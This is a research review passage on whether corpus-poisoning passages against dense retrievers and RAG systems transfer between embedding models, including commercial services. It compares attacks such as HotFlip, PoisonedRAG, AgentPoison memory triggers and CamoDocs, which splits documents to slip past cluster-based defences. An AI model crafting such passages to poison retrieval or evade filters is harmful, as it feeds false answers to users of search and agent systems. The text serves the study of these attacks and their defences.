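The largest gap is on MS MARCO with 50 passages, not in the cell that Li and colleagues singled out. The 80.9% does not look like a mistake, because Zhong and colleagues report it again in a separate test of passage length, alongside 81.6% for 20-token passages and 79.2% for 100-token passages. The model or the set-up probably differed. The 2026 study's results agree with the rerun, but it is not an independent check because it shares three authors and the faster attack code with the 2025 paper.

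The discrepancy affects how vulnerable Contriever-ms appears. The 2023 figures suggest that fine-tuning Contriever on MS MARCO gives substantial protection, since it cut the success rate of 50 passages on that collection from 98.6% to 34.9%. In the rerun, the rates were 97.7% for Contriever and 95.3% for Contriever-ms.

The correction does not affect the transfer results. Li and colleagues measured source success again for every grid and transferred sets of 10 or 50 passages, never a single one. The pair that Zhong and colleagues named is Contriever to Contriever-ms, so its source success is Contriever's, which replicated almost exactly (99.4% and 99.2%). If anything, the correction slightly strengthens their negative result, because Contriever's passages failed on Contriever-ms even though that model is an easy target for passages optimised against it.

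### How far the design limits the finding

All three studies used one family of optimisers, HotFlip with clustered queries. A stronger optimiser would allow a better test of transfer, because it could produce passages that work on modern encoders in the first place. *TROPT* achieved 72% to 76% success on the source model with other optimisers, for a chosen set of queries. The 2026 study lacked this kind of success on Qwen3. Better-optimised passages might not transfer better, however, because they might only fit their source model more closely.

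All the transfer results also come from 50-token passages, though the effect of length can vary by model. In Zhong and colleagues' test on Contriever-ms, passages of 20 tokens or more worked about equally well. But when they attacked ColBERT, a retriever that keeps a separate vector for every token, lengthening the passages from 50 to 250 tokens raised success from 11.5% to 20.1%. All the transfer queries were in English.

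The broad query scope probably matters most, because a passage aimed at many queries can have little relevance to any one of them. Chang and colleagues optimise a separate text for each query, and they also saw success fall when they changed the embedding model, though not always to zero.

Later work with HotFlip agrees with the three studies. *VerTox* (2026) trains a language model to write adversarial texts and uses HotFlip as a baseline. On a scale from 0 to 1, the HotFlip passages averaged 0.00 on the encoder BGE-base over eight sets of queries, and no more than 0.01 on four other targets. Strings of random tokens averaged 0.01 on BGE-base, which suggests that HotFlip passages perform about as well as random text on an unfamiliar model. The fluent texts that *VerTox* generated averaged 0.76 on the same encoder.

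The studies that report substantial transfer all depart from the shared design. Qian's average of 64.7% comes from using one passage per query, each starting as that query's top genuine result. *RefineRAG* (2026) optimised generated texts on Contriever and reports attack success of up to 0.70 on Natural Questions with Contriever-ms and ANCE as retrievers. However, that rate measures the output of a complete question-answering system, and Contriever-ms is related to Contriever.

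*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to contradicting these findings. It tested passages made on SimLM, a BERT-sized encoder, by HotFlip and other methods against DPR, ColBERTv2 and two rerankers, and some of the attacks transferred. But each passage imitated a single document that already ranked first for some query, and the definition of success was much looser. A passage succeeded if it outscored the lowest-ranked relevant document, whatever that document's rank. On TREC DL 19, a set of web queries with about 95 relevant documents each, even texts made by adding random noise to a document's vectors succeeded 73.5% of the time on SimLM itself, though only 2.3% of them reached the top ten. The method that transferred best uses no gradients. It replaces 30% of the top-ranked document's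 tokens at random, which leaves most of the original wording for any model to match.

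## Transfer between a model and its fine-tuned or related versions

The evidence only partly supports the expectation that adversarial passages transfer better between a model and its fine-tuned version than between unrelated models. Better transfer would make sense because a fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights and usually keeps its architecture and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that GASLITE passages transferred within three groups of related models, one of which was Contriever and Contriever-ms. Zhong and colleagues had found almost no transfer from Contriever to Contriever-ms. The two teams targeted different ranges of queries, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

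### What related models share

Two models may share a pretrained base, or one may be the starting point for training the other. They may also share training data, a training objective or a tokenizer. A shared tokenizer matters because it splits a given text into the same sequence of tokens for both models. Models also differ in pooling, the step that turns the token vectors into one passage vector. Some average the token vectors (mean pooling), while others keep only the vector of a special first token.

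The table lists six pairs, roughly from most to least closely related. The data company Snowflake trained the encoder Arctic from E5. The encoders aMPNet and mMPNet build on MPNet, a pretrained language model about the size of BERT. For each pair, the HotFlip rate is the highest in either direction across the four grids that Li and colleagues published for Natural Questions.

| Pair | Shared | Different | Transfer |
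|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever and Contriever-ms | parent's weights, tokenizer, pooling, dot product | further training on MS MARCO | present with GASLITE, up to 8.9% with HotFlip |
| E5 and Arctic | parent's weights, tokenizer, cosine similarity | later training, pooling | present with GASLITE |
| aMPNet and mMPNet | pretrained base, tokenizer | later training, pooling, similarity score | present with GASLITE |
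| DPR-nq and DPR-mul | pretrained base, tokenizer, objective, some data | DPR-mul's additional data | at most 0.5% with HotFlip |
| Contriever and DPR | pretrained base, tokenizer, dot product | data, training method | at most 0.2% with HotFlip |
| DPR and ANCE | dot product, contrastive training | pretrained base, tokenizer, data | at most 0.2% with HotFlip |

Adversarial passages may transfer poorly even between closely related models, as the two DPR models show. Both started from the same BERT network and were trained with the same objective, partly on the same questions. Yet even in the grid with the most transfer, DPR-mul's passages were only about one eightieth as successful against DPR-nq as against DPR-mul itself.

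### Transfer within model families

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the passages they had built with each of their nine models against the other eight. Each passage was a fixed message followed by about 100 optimised tokens. They had not optimised the passages for transfer. Transfer was limited overall and occurred mainly within the three families at the top of the table. It was strong for passages aimed at a single concept and weaker for those aimed at queries of every kind.

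The MPNet result is the most surprising of the three because neither model is derived from the other. The two models also use different pooling, and aMPNet scores by cosine similarity while mMPNet scores by dot product. Vector length doesn't affect cosine similarity, so a passage built on aMPNet that succeeds under mMPNet probably does so because its vector points in a suitable direction under both.

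Shared wording could explain some of the transfer. GASLITE often fills a passage with words from the queries it targets, and any competent encoder responds to those. But the words are the same for every model, so wording alone does not easily explain why transfer was concentrated within families. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's controls for queries about one concept, the message without any optimised text averaged 0% on seven models and 7% on the other two, Contriever-ms and GTR-T5. One passage filled with sample queries averaged 16% on Contriever and 0% on the other eight models. Wording is therefore a serious alternative explanation mainly when Contriever is the target.

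Source success also fell as the scope widened, though by very different amounts. The table shows source success rates, in per cent, for the six models in the three families.

| Source model | One concept, 10 passages | Every kind of query, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 100.0 | 93.6 |
| Contriever-ms | 99.9 | 53.9 |
| Arctic | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| E5 | 70.4 | 9.5 |
| mMPNet | 55.6 | 5.7 |
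| aMPNet | 26.5 | 0.5 |

Broad passages built on aMPNet are therefore almost useless for measuring transfer, and those built on E5 and mMPNet are not much better. Contriever is the best source model for testing how query scope affects transfer, because its passages worked almost as well on Contriever itself for broad queries as for narrow ones. If its broad passages transferred less well to Contriever-ms than its narrow ones, weak performance on Contriever could not be the main reason.

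### Why the results for Contriever differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the direction of transfer. The near-zero rates reported by Zhong and colleagues and Li and colleagues are for transfer from Contriever to Contriever-ms. In the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model to its more easily attacked parent, the rates were 0.8% to 8.9%. Describing transfer as "between" the two models can hide this large difference.

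*Phantom* found more transfer from Contriever to Contriever-ms than either HotFlip study did, so direction is not the whole explanation. In its tests on queries with a trigger word, a passage built on Contriever reached Contriever-ms's top five 16% of the time. The studies' set-ups also differ.

| | Zhong and colleagues | *Phantom* | Ben-Tov and Sharif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | HotFlip | HotFlip | GASLITE |
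| Optimised tokens | 50 | usually 128 | about 100 |
| Query scope | every kind | queries with one trigger word | one query, one concept, every kind |
| Success | top 20 | top 5 | top 10 |
| Contriever to Contriever-ms | below 0.5% | 16% | present, weaker for broad queries |

The measure of success cannot explain the higher transfer, because the studies that found it required a place in the top five or top ten, which is harder to reach than the top 20. The choice of collection probably doesn't explain it either, since Li and colleagues reached the same negative conclusion on MS MARCO, the collection that Ben-Tov and Sharif used.

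A stronger optimiser was not necessary either, because *Phantom* used HotFlip, but it may still help. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's single-query tests on Contriever, HotFlip passages had an average dot product of 1.32 with their query, compared with 3.45 for GASLITE passages. Raising a passage's score after it reaches the top results doesn't change its success rate on the source model, but the passage could then lose more of its score on another model and still rank highly. The benefit depends on how much of the gain carries over to Contriever-ms, since some of it comes from long vectors.

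The evidence on passage length is mixed. In Zhong and colleagues' test on Contriever-ms, extra length beyond 20 tokens made little difference. In *Phantom*, which tested one trigger word on Contriever, success rose from about 18% with 32 optimised tokens to 44% with 64 and 96% with 128. The tasks differ because *Phantom*'s passages also carry an instruction for the language model, and the optimised tokens have to offset its effect on the vector. Both length tests measured success only on the model under attack, not on a related model, so length remains a possible cause.

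Query scope is the best-supported explanation. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that transfer weakened as scope widened, with the same optimiser, optimised text length and cutoff, although the number of passages changed. *Phantom*'s result fits that pattern, because queries that share a trigger word have more in common than a random sample of searches. The 16% is a rough figure, however, because the paper's main tests used 25 queries per trigger, and 16% of those would be four queries. Word matching is unlikely to explain the result, since passages that simply repeated the trigger word never reached the top five in the tests *Phantom* reports.

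*HijackRAG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports high transfer among Contriever, Contriever-ms and ANCE. Its passages start from the target query, and the version for attackers without access to the model's weights leaves the query unchanged. This shared query text is the most likely reason for the high transfer, since HotFlip passages almost never transfer between ANCE and Contriever. The result therefore provides little evidence about transfer between related models.

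### How much protection fine-tuning gives

An organisation may fine-tune a public embedding model on private data. An attacker would then have the parent model but not the fine-tuned version, so the attack would depend on transfer from the parent to the fine-tuned model. For Contriever, the transfer rate in this direction ranges from almost zero for broad queries to 16% for queries with a trigger word.

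Contriever-ms is a fairly extreme example of fine-tuning. MS MARCO's training set has more than 500,000 query–passage pairs, and Ben-Tov and Sharif list nDCG@10 scores on that collection of 20.6 for Contriever and 40.7 for Contriever-ms, on a scale from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning on a few thousand of a company's own documents might change the model much less, and more of an attacker's passages might still work. The near-zero rates for broad queries are therefore not a reliable estimate for light fine-tuning.

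Passages can still transfer after substantial changes to a model. Snowflake built Arctic by training E5 further and replacing mean pooling with the first token's vector, yet passages transferred between the two. However, broad HotFlip passages made against ReasonEmbed succeeded on 24% of HotpotQA queries under that model and on fewer than 1% under the Qwen3 embedding model, although both build on Qwen3. Fine-tuning seems to protect much better against broad HotFlip passages than against narrow ones.

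### Similar training without shared weights

Models can also resemble each other because their developers trained them in similar ways. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on AI agents that look up past examples in a memory. Their attack places the same short trigger phrase in the user's query and in a few malicious memory entries. It optimises the phrase so that all queries containing it cluster tightly in the vector space, away from ordinary queries. A lookup counts as a success only if every entry it returns is malicious.

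Triggers were transferred among five encoders and also tested on an OpenAI embedding model. DPR, ANCE and BGE (an earlier relative of BGE-M3) were trained contrastively, while REALM and ORQA were trained jointly with the model that uses their results. Triggers generally transferred fairly well, and better between encoders with the same kind of training. This held for all three agents tested, which handled driving, question answering and health records.

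The result does not carry over directly to adversarial passages, because the attacker adds the trigger to both the query and the memory entry, so the two share text whichever encoder is used. DPR and ANCE fall into the same training group here, but HotFlip passages transferred between them at most 0.2% of the time. Triggers that were not optimised against an encoder can also work in this setting. Chen and colleagues compared their optimised triggers with BadChain's, which are phrases generated by a language model. With contrastively trained retrievers and ChatGPT as the agent's language model, BadChain's triggers achieved retrieval success of 43%, 49% and 11% on the three agents, compared with 80%, 66% and 99% for the optimised triggers. Transfer of an optimised trigger is therefore evidence of similarity between encoders only to the extent that it exceeds what an unoptimised phrase achieves.

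Chen and colleagues attribute the transfer to similar training data, but their grouping is by training method, and encoders trained by the same method may also have similar training data. For the driving agent, they trained one retriever with each method on the same driving data. If the other encoders in that comparison also had the same data, the training method would be the likelier reason for the grouping. *Towards Hijacking the Actions of Large Language Model-based Applications* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) varied the similarity of both training data and architecture, and found that adversarial prompts transferred best from stand-in retrievers that shared the target's training data rather than its architecture.

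### Separating shared data from shared weights

None of these experiments makes that separation for inserted passages. Within each of Ben-Tov and Sharif's three families, the models share a pretrained base and much of their training data. Eight of the nine models had trained on MS MARCO, yet transfer occurred mainly within families, so training on the same dataset was not enough to produce transfer. Contriever and DPR show that a shared BERT base and tokenizer were not enough either, at least for broad HotFlip passages.

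A direct test would need four models. Researchers could pretrain two networks with the same architecture, tokenizer and text, but different random starting weights. They would then fine-tune a copy of each network on dataset A and another copy on dataset B, with no overlap between the datasets and no other difference in training. Passages built on the first network's version for dataset A would go to the other three models:

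| Target model | Pretrained weights | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| First network, dataset B | same | different |
| Second network, dataset A | different | same |
| Second network, dataset B | different | different |

If shared weights matter more than shared fine-tuning data, the first target should retrieve more of the adversarial passages than the second. The third shows how much transfer comes from the common architecture, tokenizer and pretraining text. A fifth model with a different architecture, fine-tuned on dataset A, would show whether architecture adds to transfer. The test would also need the usual controls for whether the passages succeed on the source model and whether they are retrieved simply because they are relevant. Testing copies of each model saved at intervals during fine-tuning would show how much training it takes before passages built on the parent stop working.

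## Transfer to and from commercial embedding services

Providers of commercial embedding services keep their models' weights and training data private, so nobody else can run a controlled comparison of either. They often do not say which base model they started from. Customers send text and receive vectors. An attacker therefore cannot compute gradients on the model, and usually cannot tell how closely it is related to any open one.

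### What a service hides and what it returns

A search system may hide its embedding vectors from users, but an attacker who knows which service it relies on can open an account there and get the same vectors for any text. The attacker can then optimise passages directly on the service, as *TROPT* did with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Transfer matters when the attacker does not know which service the system uses, or wants to finish the passage before querying the service.

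The vectors also reveal much about the texts they encode. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) trained models to reconstruct short texts of 60 to 80 characters from their vectors alone. The models recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly from text-embedding-3-small's vectors. An outsider can therefore learn much about how a service arranges texts without seeing its weights.

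According to Alibaba Cloud's *Synchronous API details*, the commercial model text-embedding-v4 belongs to the Qwen3 embedding series, which also includes models that anyone can download. This makes it a useful test of whether adversarial passages built with open models also work against a closed model from the same series.

### The eight-model matrix

Chang and colleagues measured transfer in both directions between open and commercial models. The commercial models were text-embedding-3-small, text-embedding-v4 and Voyage AI's voyage-3.5-lite. The open models were Contriever-ms, three sizes of Qwen3, and a GTE model with 139 million parameters, which is different from the 7-billion-parameter GTE on which HotFlip failed.

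The queries came from FiQA, a collection of about 58,000 financial documents. For each query, the researchers searched for a ten-token fragment, using a method that doesn't need the embedding model's weights, and placed it before a fixed instruction telling a language model to answer "Yes". The attack again counted as successful if the resulting passage ranked in the top five. In the main tests, which used GTE, the instruction never reached the top five without a fragment, so the fragment has to supply the similarity to the query.

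The table gives success rates in per cent, with success on the source model along the diagonal. The last row gives the average success rate on each target from the seven other sources.

| Source ↓ / Target → | GTE | Contriever-ms | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | text-embedding-v4 | Voyage | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE | **100** | 40 | 90 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 20 |
| Contriever-ms | 40 | **100** | 90 | 90 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
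| Qwen3 0.6B | 40 | 30 | **100** | 90 | 80 | 100 | 40 | 30 |
| Qwen3 4B | 40 | 30 | 90 | **100** | 100 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40 | 40 | 90 | 90 | **100** | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| text-embedding-v4 | 40 | 40 | 90 | 90 | 90 | **100** | 60 | 20 |
| Voyage | 60 | 40 | 90 | 70 | 70 | 70 | **100** | 30 |
| OpenAI | 60 | 20 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 90 | 60 | **90** |
| Mean of other sources | 46 | 34 | 91 | 87 | 81 | 81 | 50 | 20 |

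For fragments built on Qwen3 0.6B and tested on OpenAI's model, the paper reports a success rate of 10% in its text but 30% in its matrix, where 10% is the rate for Qwen3 8B. All 64 matrix entries are multiples of ten, which would be extremely unlikely with 100 queries per pair, so each entry most likely comes from ten queries, and the discrepancy probably amounts to only two of them. With three successes out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 65%. The row and column averages are more reliable than single entries, although the same few queries were probably used throughout.

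Chang and colleagues emphasise that fragments built on one Qwen model work well on the others. These fragments averaged 91% over the 12 pairs. But fragments from the four models outside the family also averaged 81% on Qwen models, and those from Contriever-ms reached 90% on two of them. Most of the apparent family effect therefore arises because the Qwen models were easy targets in this test. Fragments from related models had the clearest advantage on the family's commercial model, text-embedding-v4, where those from its open relatives averaged 93% and those from unrelated models averaged 73%.

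The choice of target mattered much more than the choice of source. Averaged over the other seven models, sources ranged from 56% to 71% and targets from 20% to 91%. Chang and colleagues suspect that a successful attacker needs some knowledge of the target's architecture, or a good guess. That seems right for OpenAI's model, since no other model was a good substitute for it, but such knowledge was hardly necessary for text-embedding-v4, on which even the worst source reached 60%.

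### OpenAI's model as source and as target

Chang and colleagues report that fragments built with OpenAI's model transferred widely, averaging 71% on the other seven models. They reached at least 60% on all of these except Contriever-ms, where they reached 20%. Including the 90% on OpenAI's own model, the average was 74%. Fragments built on the other seven models averaged only 20% on OpenAI's.

The average for OpenAI's fragments is high partly because it excludes the hardest target, OpenAI's own model, which every other source's average includes. It is fairer to compare each pair of sources only on the six remaining models. On those targets, OpenAI's fragments averaged 73% against 72% for GTE's, and tied with text-embedding-v4's at 68%. The largest gap was with Contriever-ms's, at 80% to 65%. OpenAI's model stands out for how poorly other models' fragments work on it, rather than for how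 well its own fragments transfer.

One possible reason comes from a separate experiment on token position, though Chang and colleagues do not connect it with transfer between models. They moved fragments optimised for the start of a text to later positions. On most models, success stayed above 50% wherever the fragment was placed, but on OpenAI's it fell from 80% to nearly zero once the fragment began at position 20.

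A second test scattered the ten tokens at random through the text. The success rates were:

- 91% on Qwen3 4B, 90% on GTE and 88% on Voyage
- 86% on text-embedding-v4 and 80% on Qwen3 8B
- 68% on Qwen3 0.6B
- 22% on Contriever-ms
- 6% on OpenAI's model

From these results, Chang and colleagues infer that OpenAI's model encodes token positions more explicitly than the others. Its architecture is secret, so they can judge this only from its outputs. Sensitivity to position does not protect the model, because optimising the fragment directly for the end of the text still gave 60%.

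Sensitivity to position could explain why transfer is so lopsided. On a model that mostly ignores order, different arrangements of the ten tokens score about the same, so the search may produce a fragment with the right words for OpenAI's model in the wrong order. A fragment built on OpenAI's model has an order that works for that model, and the same order will also work on a model that is less sensitive to it.

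Contriever-ms does not fit this account. It was the second most sensitive model in the scattering test, yet its fragments had the lowest average of any source, 56%. The transfer test also kept every fragment at the start of the text, so the fragment's location could not have affected the results, though the order of its tokens could have. Shuffling the tokens of fragments that failed on OpenAI's model would test this directly. If those fragments have the right words in the wrong order, some shuffled versions should succeed.

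The target may have a higher threshold. OpenAI's model was the only one on which the direct attack fell short of 100%, so a fragment may have a smaller margin for losing similarity there. Chang and colleagues report how strongly genuine documents compete on each collection, but not how this varies across models on FiQA. Without those figures, we cannot tell whether fragments made for other models lose more similarity under OpenAI's model or just face stronger competition from genuine documents.

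A small case study also found no transfer to text-embedding-3-small. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested adversarial documents built with MiniLM on a network security vendor's collection of 156,777 technical documents, and none of the adversarial documents were retrieved in any of three scenarios. Documents built with OpenAI's model ranked first or second in all three. But the MiniLM documents had also been written for general security collections, while the vendor's collection is full of product names, code and configuration syntax. Because the study changed the model and the collection together, the failure is weak evidence about the effect of either one alone.

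### Whole passages built on Contriever

Qian's reported average of 64.7% is for whole passages of about 100 tokens. Each passage started as the top genuine result for its query. Qian optimised it on Contriever, and a language model added a sentence containing a false claim. To test the commercial services, Qian kept the finished passages fixed and rebuilt the index of 361,000 Natural Questions passages with each service's vectors. The table shows how often the passage reached the top ten results and how often the generated answer endorsed the false claim.

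| Retriever | Passage in top ten (%) | Answer endorses the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever (source) | 84.6 | 57.5 |
| DPR | 72.8 | 44.1 |
| BGE-base | 67.3 | 40.6 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 (OpenAI) | 64.7 | 39.8 |
| ColBERTv2 | 61.4 | 37.2 |
| Cohere embed-v3 | 57.2 | 34.6 |
| Average of the five targets | 64.7 | 39.3 |

The passages kept about three quarters of their success on the source model when tested on OpenAI's model, and two thirds on Cohere's. Results on the commercial models were similar to those on the open ones. One did slightly better than ColBERTv2 and the other slightly worse, and all five targets were within 16 points of each other.

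It is unclear how much of this success comes from the optimisation. Qian tested an unoptimised version, in which the language model adds the false claim directly to the original passage, and it reached the top ten for 38.2% of queries, but that figure is for Contriever only. If the rate were the same on the commercial models, the optimisation would have added about 27 percentage points on OpenAI's model and 19 on Cohere's.

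Under Contriever, the unoptimised passage starts in first place, and adding one sentence pushes it out of the top ten for most queries. There is no good reason to assume that this would hold for another encoder. The effect is large for one sentence, and other encoders may be less sensitive to the addition. Results from *VerTox* suggest that plain relevant text can do well on a Cohere model. Texts that a language model wrote from a prompt, with no optimisation against any retriever, averaged 0.66 on that model on a scale from 0 to 1, with averages from 0.53 to 0.87 on individual query sets. The tasks differ too much for these scores to replace the missing baseline, but they show that it could be high.

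In another of Qian's controls, starting from a random passage in the collection instead of the top result lowered success on Contriever from 85.2% to 63.1%. So on the source model, the optimisation could make an irrelevant passage rank highly for well over half the queries. Repeating this control on the commercial models would help, because if such passages also worked under ada-002 or embed-v3, the original passage's relevance could not be the reason.

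### CamoDocs and the difference between retrieval and answers

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also attacked ada-002, but did not optimise its documents to rank highly. A language model first writes one set of texts that answers the query correctly and another that supports a chosen wrong answer. The attack splits both sets into pieces and uses ANCE as a surrogate to replace some tokens in the correct pieces. The replacements push the pieces' vectors apart so that defences that look for tight clusters will miss the finished documents. The attack then joins each altered piece to one from the second set, giving ten documents per query.

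The tests used 1,000 HotpotQA queries, and Llama-3.1-8B generated the answers. They measured the share of queries for which the system gave the attacker's answer under each of seven defences.

| Retriever | Average over seven defences (%) | Lowest (%) | With reranking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 60.8 | 29.1 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.2 | 25.0 | 59.9 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 41.0 | 20.9 | 60.2 |

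OpenAI's ada-002 was the most resistant of the three models on average, but with a reranker the attack did about equally well on all of them. The reranker may have promoted documents that ada-002 had retrieved but ranked low, which would mean that ada-002 resisted the attack mostly by ranking those documents lower. Jung and colleagues do not report retrieval ranks for these tests, so this explanation cannot be checked against their results.

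The choice of collection also favours the attack. With Contriever and the same language model, the average was 61% on HotpotQA, 32% on Natural Questions and 25% on MS MARCO. Chang and colleagues found that false statements about HotpotQA questions reached Contriever's top five every time without any optimisation. Jung and colleagues tested the other two retrievers only on HotpotQA, so ada-002 might have yielded far fewer wrong answers on web search queries such as those in MS MARCO.

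The spread of the vectors did carry over from the surrogate. Jung and colleagues compared their optimised token replacements with random ones, measuring both with the encoder that one defence, TrustRAG, uses to find clusters. With Contriever as the retriever, the average cosine distance between an attack's documents was 0.159 for the optimised replacements and 0.101 for the random ones, and the success rates against TrustRAG were 29.1% and 16.3%. Changes optimised on one encoder can therefore have the intended effect under another, but here that effect was to avoid a filter, not to gain rank. Whether a CamoDocs document reaches the top results under ada-002 depends mainly on the relevant text that the language model wrote.

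### Why these rates are so much higher

The HotFlip studies found almost no transfer between unrelated open models. Some of the newer tests used the same pairs of models, so the choice of models cannot explain the difference in results.

| Source and target | Passages for queries of every kind | One text per query |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever to DPR | 0.0% | 72.8% |
| Contriever-ms to Qwen3 8B | below 1% | 70% |
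| Qwen3 8B to Contriever-ms | below 1% | 40% |

Qian attributes the high rate on DPR to its architectural similarity to Contriever. The first row makes this doubtful, because the architectures were just as similar when the transfer rate was zero. The cutoff does not explain the gap either, since the broad passages only had to reach the top 20. FiQA is also much smaller than the collections in the HotFlip studies, which may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain a rise from below 1% to 70%.

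The main difference is query scope, which also affected transfer in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests. A passage targeting one query can include words about its subject, which other competent encoders will also match to the query.

Chang and colleagues' fragments show signs of this. One published example, for a question about a series of fantasy novels, consists mostly of words from the question or close to it. In the FiQA fragments, the most common word is "business". After a paraphrasing model rewrote the FiQA questions, the fragments still reached the top five more than 90% of the time, so they seem to match a question's subject as well as its exact wording.

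Relevant words cannot fully explain the transfer, since they should also have helped on OpenAI's model, where fragments from Contriever-ms never succeeded. The transfer matrix also lacks a baseline text that just repeats the query, which an attacker can write without any source model. Until someone tests that baseline on the same eight models, a 60% success rate on a commercial service does not show that optimising on a different model helped the attacker.

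Qian's results on Contriever suggest that adversarial passages quickly become less effective as they target more queries. A passage optimised for one query reached the top ten 84.6% of the time, compared with 76.3% for two related queries and 58.4% for five. Qian measured these rates on the source model and did not test the multi-query passages on other retrievers.

### Commercial models without a transfer test

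The commercial evidence covers few models, some of them old. Qian used ada-002, as did Jung and colleagues. OpenAI released that model in 2022 and followed it with the text-embedding-3 models in 2024. The rate of 64.7% on ada-002 cannot be used to predict the rate on its successor. Fragments from Contriever-ms never succeeded on text-embedding-3-small, but those texts were much less relevant to their queries than Qian's passages.

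Several other commercial models are missing from the transfer tests by Chang and colleagues, Qian, and Jung and colleagues:

- OpenAI's larger text-embedding-3-large
- Google's Gemini embedding models
- Cohere's Embed 4, the successor to the version that Qian tested
- the full-size voyage-3.5
- mistral-embed, from the French company Mistral
- qwen3.7-text-embedding, a newer model that appears in Alibaba Cloud's *Synchronous API* documentation

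A test on the successor to text-embedding-v4 would be especially informative. Attackers could target text-embedding-v4 with fragments crafted on open Qwen3 models, and the test would show whether such fragments still work on the next generation.

The lack of transfer tests for passages aimed at a whole subject is a larger gap than the absence of any particular model. All the transfer rates for commercial services come from texts built for single queries. *TROPT* built subject-wide passages on both E5 and text-embedding-3-small, using 61 queries about Harry Potter and keeping another 62 for testing. Trying each set of passages on the other model would be an easy first test.

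## Passages that read as relevant text, and passages built against several models

In tests with one text per query, including those of SilentRetrieval and CamoDocs on commercial services, much of the transfer could come from ordinary relevance instead of optimisation. A few studies report enough about their unoptimised texts to show how much optimisation adds and how much of that gain remains on a different model.

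### Relevant wording and encoder-specific strings

Suppose users ask how often they should water a cactus, and an attacker wants them to find a shop. The attacker could write: "How often should you water a cactus? New owners always ask us that at the Mill Street shop, where we sell cacti, pots and watering cans." This answers nothing, but nearly all of it concerns the question. Alternatively, the attacker could put the shop's address after a string like "umber ##quay lattice nineteen velo tin", the kind of thing a token search might find to have a suitable vector under one encoder. (Both are made-up examples, and no search produced the string.)

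Both passages might rank first under the encoder the attacker used. An unrelated encoder and BM25, which matches words, should also rank the first one highly, but there is no reason to expect either to favour the second. Another test is to swap a few words for synonyms. This should barely change the first passage's similarity to the query under an encoder, but it could greatly reduce the second's, which depends on the exact tokens.

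Real adversarial passages are often mixtures of the two, so a raw success rate on the target model doesn't reveal which part did the work. A better measure compares each passage with the same text before optimisation:

share of the gain that transfers = (T_opt − T_base) / (S_opt − S_base)

Here S and T are the success rates on the source and target models, with and without optimisation. If a relevant text starts at 70% on both models, and optimisation raises it to 100% on the source and 85% on the target, half of the gain has transferred. The measure fails when the unoptimised text already succeeds almost everywhere, because there is no gain to transfer.

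### Passages that contain the question

The simplest way to make a text relevant is to copy the question into it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) builds each text from a prefix that gets it into the search results and a false statement, written by a language model, that supports the attacker's chosen answer. In the black-box variant, the prefix is the target question, word for word, so the attacker needs no embedding model. In the white-box variant, HotFlip starts from the question and changes its tokens to raise the text's similarity to the original question under the retriever in use.

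Zou and colleagues inserted five texts for each of 100 questions per collection and retrieved the top five results. They measured retrieval with an F1 score, which here equals the average share of a question's five texts that reach the top five. This is stricter than ASR@5, for which one text in the top five is enough. The table gives the shares in per cent.

| Retriever | Natural Questions, question copied | Natural Questions, HotFlip | MS MARCO, question copied | MS MARCO, HotFlip |
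|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 96 | 100 | 89 | 94 |
| Contriever-ms | 98 | 100 | 91 | 99 |
| ANCE | 96 | 97 | 91 | 90 |

On HotpotQA, every figure was 100%. The HotFlip columns show white-box attacks on each retriever, not transfer. Copying the question did nearly as well as optimising against the retriever, and slightly better on ANCE with MS MARCO. Copying took about a microsecond per text, compared with 26 seconds for optimisation.

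A copied question has no source model, so its success on three retrievers is not transfer in the usual sense. But it would look like nearly perfect transfer if a study started from such a text, optimised it on Contriever and then tested it on ANCE.

The false statement also adds to the text's relevance. Without the question, 48% of the texts reached Contriever's top five on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 36% on MS MARCO. Chang and colleagues found similar figures for unoptimised false statements on the same retriever. The question alone always reached the top five, but the system then gave the attacker's answer for at most 6% of questions.

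The gap is smaller when measured by how often the texts changed the final answer. With Contriever as the retriever and Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the black-box texts produced the chosen answer for 97% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 69% for the statement alone. On MS MARCO, the rates were 91% and 57%. On HotpotQA, the statement alone succeeded every time.

Copying the question may work less well on other encoders, since the success of Ben-Tov and Sharif's pasted queries varied widely between models.

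### How much optimisation adds to a relevant text

*Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds 32 optimised tokens to the front of PoisonedRAG's texts. The method combines gradients from the retriever and the language model, so that each token replacement is chosen both to get the passage retrieved and to produce the false answer. Because the two models have different vocabularies and split text differently, the method learns a mapping between their token vectors. It also spreads the retriever's gradients over individual characters, then regroups them into the language model's tokens.

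They optimised texts on either Contriever-ms or BGE-base and tested them on the other, using 100 MS MARCO queries with one text per query. The table shows the percentage of queries for which the text ranked in the top five. Where there are two figures, the first is for texts optimised with Llama 3 as the language model and the second is for texts optimised with Qwen2.

| Text | Contriever-ms | BGE-base |
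|---|---|---|
| No optimised tokens | 98 | 70 |
| Tokens optimised for the language model only | 96, 96 | 74, 73 |
| Tokens optimised with the other retriever | 96, 100 | 87, 80 |
| Tokens optimised with the same retriever | 100, 100 | 99, 99 |

*Joint-GCG* singles out transfer from BGE-base to Contriever-ms as a sign that some adversarial features work across architectures. But the unoptimised text already reached 98% on Contriever-ms, which left almost no room for improvement, so the transferred texts' results of 96% and 100% are not evidence that the optimisation transferred.

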